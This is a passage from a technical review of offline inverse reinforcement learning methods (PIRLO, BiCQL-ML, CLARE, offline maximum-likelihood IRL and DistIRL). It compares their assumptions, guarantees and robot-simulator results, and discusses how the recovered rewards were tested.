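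Their algorithm PIRLO also allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. It sorts candidate rewards into those that are feasible with high probability, those that are not, and those that can't be classified from the data. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using it to check rewards from other IRL methods, and they tried it on the highway recordings from the previous section. It works only when the sets of states and actions are finite and the expert is consistent. An IRL method can still pick a reward from the unclassified group, as the max-margin rule often does, but the choice then depends on the method's selection rule as well as the data.

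### Marking down unseen actions

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, tries to stop the learner from overvaluing actions it has never seen. The method alternates between estimating action-values Q for the current reward and updating the reward to fit Q. For the first step it uses conservative Q-learning, an existing method that adds a penalty to the usual Bellman error:

α ( log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ),

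where a_rec is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if other actions have high values, so training pushes those values down.

This formula is also α times the cross-entropy loss for predicting the recorded action with a policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp Q. With expert data alone, conservative value estimation thus amounts to behavioural cloning plus a Bellman condition, much like RCAL. If the dataset also includes weaker demonstrators, the penalty favours their actions too.

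The second step fits the reward to Q(s, a) − γ log Σ_a′ exp Q(s′, a′), a softened version of the reversed Bellman equation that CSI uses. Park proves that the alternation converges, but the proof doesn't cover the program, because it assumes a second step that chooses the reward with the highest likelihood for a fixed Q. As Park notes, that likelihood doesn't change with the reward when Q is fixed, so the program fits the reward by regression instead.

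BiCQL-ML can run on expert transitions alone, though it also accepts a general dataset that includes them. Park tested it with one or ten expert trajectories on four simulated robots. With one trajectory, it did best on three of the four. ValueDICE, an imitation method that matches the expert's distribution of states and actions, did slightly better on HalfCheetah. With ten trajectories, BiCQL-ML matched or beat the other methods on all four robots.

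With one trajectory, cloning failed on every robot, but the comparison wasn't equal. To score the learned reward, Park used it to train a new policy in the simulator with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The cloned policy was not trained in the simulator. The experiment therefore supports using the learned reward when a simulator is available later, but it doesn't show that the reward helps when only recordings are available.

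### Replacing the simulator with a learned model

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) both train several neural networks to predict the next state and run candidate policies inside these models. Both papers call their methods offline, but the methods were designed for expert recordings plus transitions from other, usually worse, policies, so they aren't truly batch.

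CLARE raises the reward on recorded transitions and lowers it on those its policy produces inside the model. To account for model uncertainty, the practical version takes all the weight off expert transitions where uncertainty is high and spreads it evenly over all recorded transitions where uncertainty is low, whoever produced them. The policy then stays where the model is reliable, but it may also imitate the weaker demonstrators.

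Yue and colleagues bound the loss by three terms: the model's error along the learned policy's path, the mismatch between the learner's and the expert's visits, and the sampling error in the expert data. The model error is multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 at γ = 0.99. The largest possible loss on the same scale is 2, so an average model error of about 1 per cent is enough to make the bound uninformative.

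CLARE was tested on D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot-control data. Each learner got either 10,000 transitions from the expert, or 5,000 from the expert and 5,000 from a random policy. The scores are the true rewards the learned policies earned in the simulator.

| Robot | CLARE, expert only | Cloning, expert only | CLARE, half random | Cloning, half random | Score of expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
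| Walker2d | 4,991 | 1,666 | 2,874 | 18 | 5,010 |
| Hopper | 2,605 | 1,436 | 1,892 | 110 | 3,603 |
| Ant | 3,940 | 1,798 | 1,960 | −428 | 5,173 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,975 | 242 | 1,114 | −87 | 10,749 |

In the expert-only columns, CLARE beat cloning without the extra data it was designed to use. This doesn't contradict Lazzati and colleagues, who show that the data can't guarantee such a reward but don't rule out a successful guess. On the mixed data, the cloned policy presumably copied the random actions too.

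The cloning baseline may also have been weak. Zeng and colleagues' cloned policy scored 4,472 on HalfCheetah, although the two studies used different samples. In their tests, CLARE scored only 437 to 841 on that robot. They attribute the low scores to the large share of non-expert data, which CLARE's policy matches along with the expert data.

Their own method, offline maximum-likelihood IRL, keeps the two kinds of data separate. It first trains the model on all available transitions. It then looks for a reward whose best policy inside the model makes the expert's actions most probable, with a penalty U(s, a) for going where the model is uncertain. If the reward is w · φ, each update moves w in the direction

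μ_E − μ̂(π),

where μ̂(π) is what the current policy accumulates inside the model. This is feature matching again, with the model in place of the simulator.

Zeng and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the model to be accurate only for the states and actions the expert visits. The guarantee covers how well the learned policy predicts the expert's actions in the expert's own states, which is also what cloning aims for. It doesn't remove the coverage problem, because a policy in the cliff example can do well by this measure and still lead the agent off the edge. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the recovered weights are close to the expert's.

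The experiments show how much the extra data matter. Every learner in the table got the same 5,000 expert demonstrations. The "medium" data are transitions from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" data add transitions from an expert.

| Robot | Cloning | Offline maximum likelihood, medium | Offline maximum likelihood, medium-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,801 | 2,453 | 3,347 | 3,512 |
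| HalfCheetah | 4,472 | 7,641 | 11,231 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | 2,329 | 3,989 | 4,201 | 5,384 |

With medium data, the method did worse than cloning on Hopper but much better on the other two robots. Scores on all three improved with the medium-expert data, which the theory predicts because these data cover the expert's states best. These data also gave the model more expert transitions than the cloned policy had.

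### Rewards that vary

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) presents DistIRL, a method that is truly batch because it needs only expert data. It replaces the single reward for each state and action with a probability distribution. For example, a food dispenser that is sometimes empty has a reward that varies from visit to visit. A cautious animal may prefer one of two dispensers with the same average reward, and a method that matches only averages can't represent the difference between them.

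DistIRL looks for a reward under which the expert's total return stochastically dominates the learner's. This means that, for any threshold, the expert is at least as likely as the learner to exceed it. If F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the expert's and the learner's returns are at most z, the reward step minimises

∫ max(0, F_E(z) − F_π(z)) dz,

plus a term that keeps the rewards close to a prior distribution. The policy step maximises a risk measure that the designer chooses, usually one that concentrates on the worst outcomes.

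The learned spread doesn't solve the coverage problem. DistIRL estimates the learner's return by adding up the rewards for the actions the learner would choose in the expert's recorded states. A learner that would go over the cliff on the first step still gets credit for the expert's later states. DistIRL also trains a network to estimate action-values, but it does so from the same recorded transitions.

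It nevertheless did well with ten trajectories from cautious experts, on robots that faced rare, large penalties. It scored 3,469 on HalfCheetah and 886 on Hopper, compared with 2,828 and 346 for cloning and 3,540 and 892 for the expert. Offline maximum-likelihood IRL scored only 826 and 192. Wu and colleagues attribute its low scores to a model built from data that didn't match the cautious experts' behaviour, because the data were collected under ordinary rewards. Extra data can therefore worsen results if they cover the wrong states.

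In a second comparison, with ordinary rewards, DistIRL scored 7,779 on HalfCheetah, and the reported score for cloning was 623 ± 56. The cloning score may be a copying error, because Zeng and colleagues report 623 ± 56 for CLARE. They report 4,472 for cloning, which is still lower than DistIRL's score.

### How researchers tested the rewards

Most of these results are policies' simulator scores, which show whether a policy works but not whether the recovered reward is the expert's.

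Some experiments test the learned reward more directly. Yue and colleagues used CLARE's reward to train a new policy in the real simulator instead of the learned model, and training was more stable than with the true reward. Zeng and colleagues used a reward learned from one dataset to label the transitions in another. A policy trained offline on those labels did about as well as one trained by running their whole method on the second dataset. In both cases the reward was useful outside the data it was learned from, but the robot and its physics stayed the same.

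Wu and colleagues compared the inferred reward with the known one on a 5 × 5 grid with two goals. One goal gave a reliable reward and the other a random one with mean 1 and variance 1. A cautious expert went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL identified both goals and the higher variance at the risky one, while a Bayesian method did not detect the variance and wrongly inferred a high reward in one corner. But an expert might also avoid a goal because its average reward is low, so the inferred reward must depend partly on the prior and the assumed attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues say that their method doesn't recover a unique true reward.

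Wu and colleagues also made an unusual check of DistIRL's rewards against outside data. They used the method to infer a reward for each change from one movement to another in 159 recordings of freely moving mice, then compared these rewards with dopamine measured in the animals' brains. The correlation between the averages was about 0.3. This was higher than for a method with fixed rewards, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and dopamine is only a proxy for what a mouse finds rewarding.

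None of the four studies retrained a policy on the recovered reward after changing the dynamics, although transfer is a main reason to want a reward. Conservative methods may do badly in such a test. CLARE builds its caution into the reward, which therefore reflects what the dataset contains as well as what the expert wants. If a new street opens, a learner with such a reward may avoid it only because it is missing from the data. Offline maximum-likelihood IRL keeps the uncertainty penalty separate from the reward, so one can at least remove the penalty before using the reward elsewhere.

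The test would be easy to run because the robot simulators already have known rewards. One could change a robot's weight or the friction of the ground, train a new policy on the recovered reward, and score that policy with the true reward. A policy cloned from the original expert would be the baseline.
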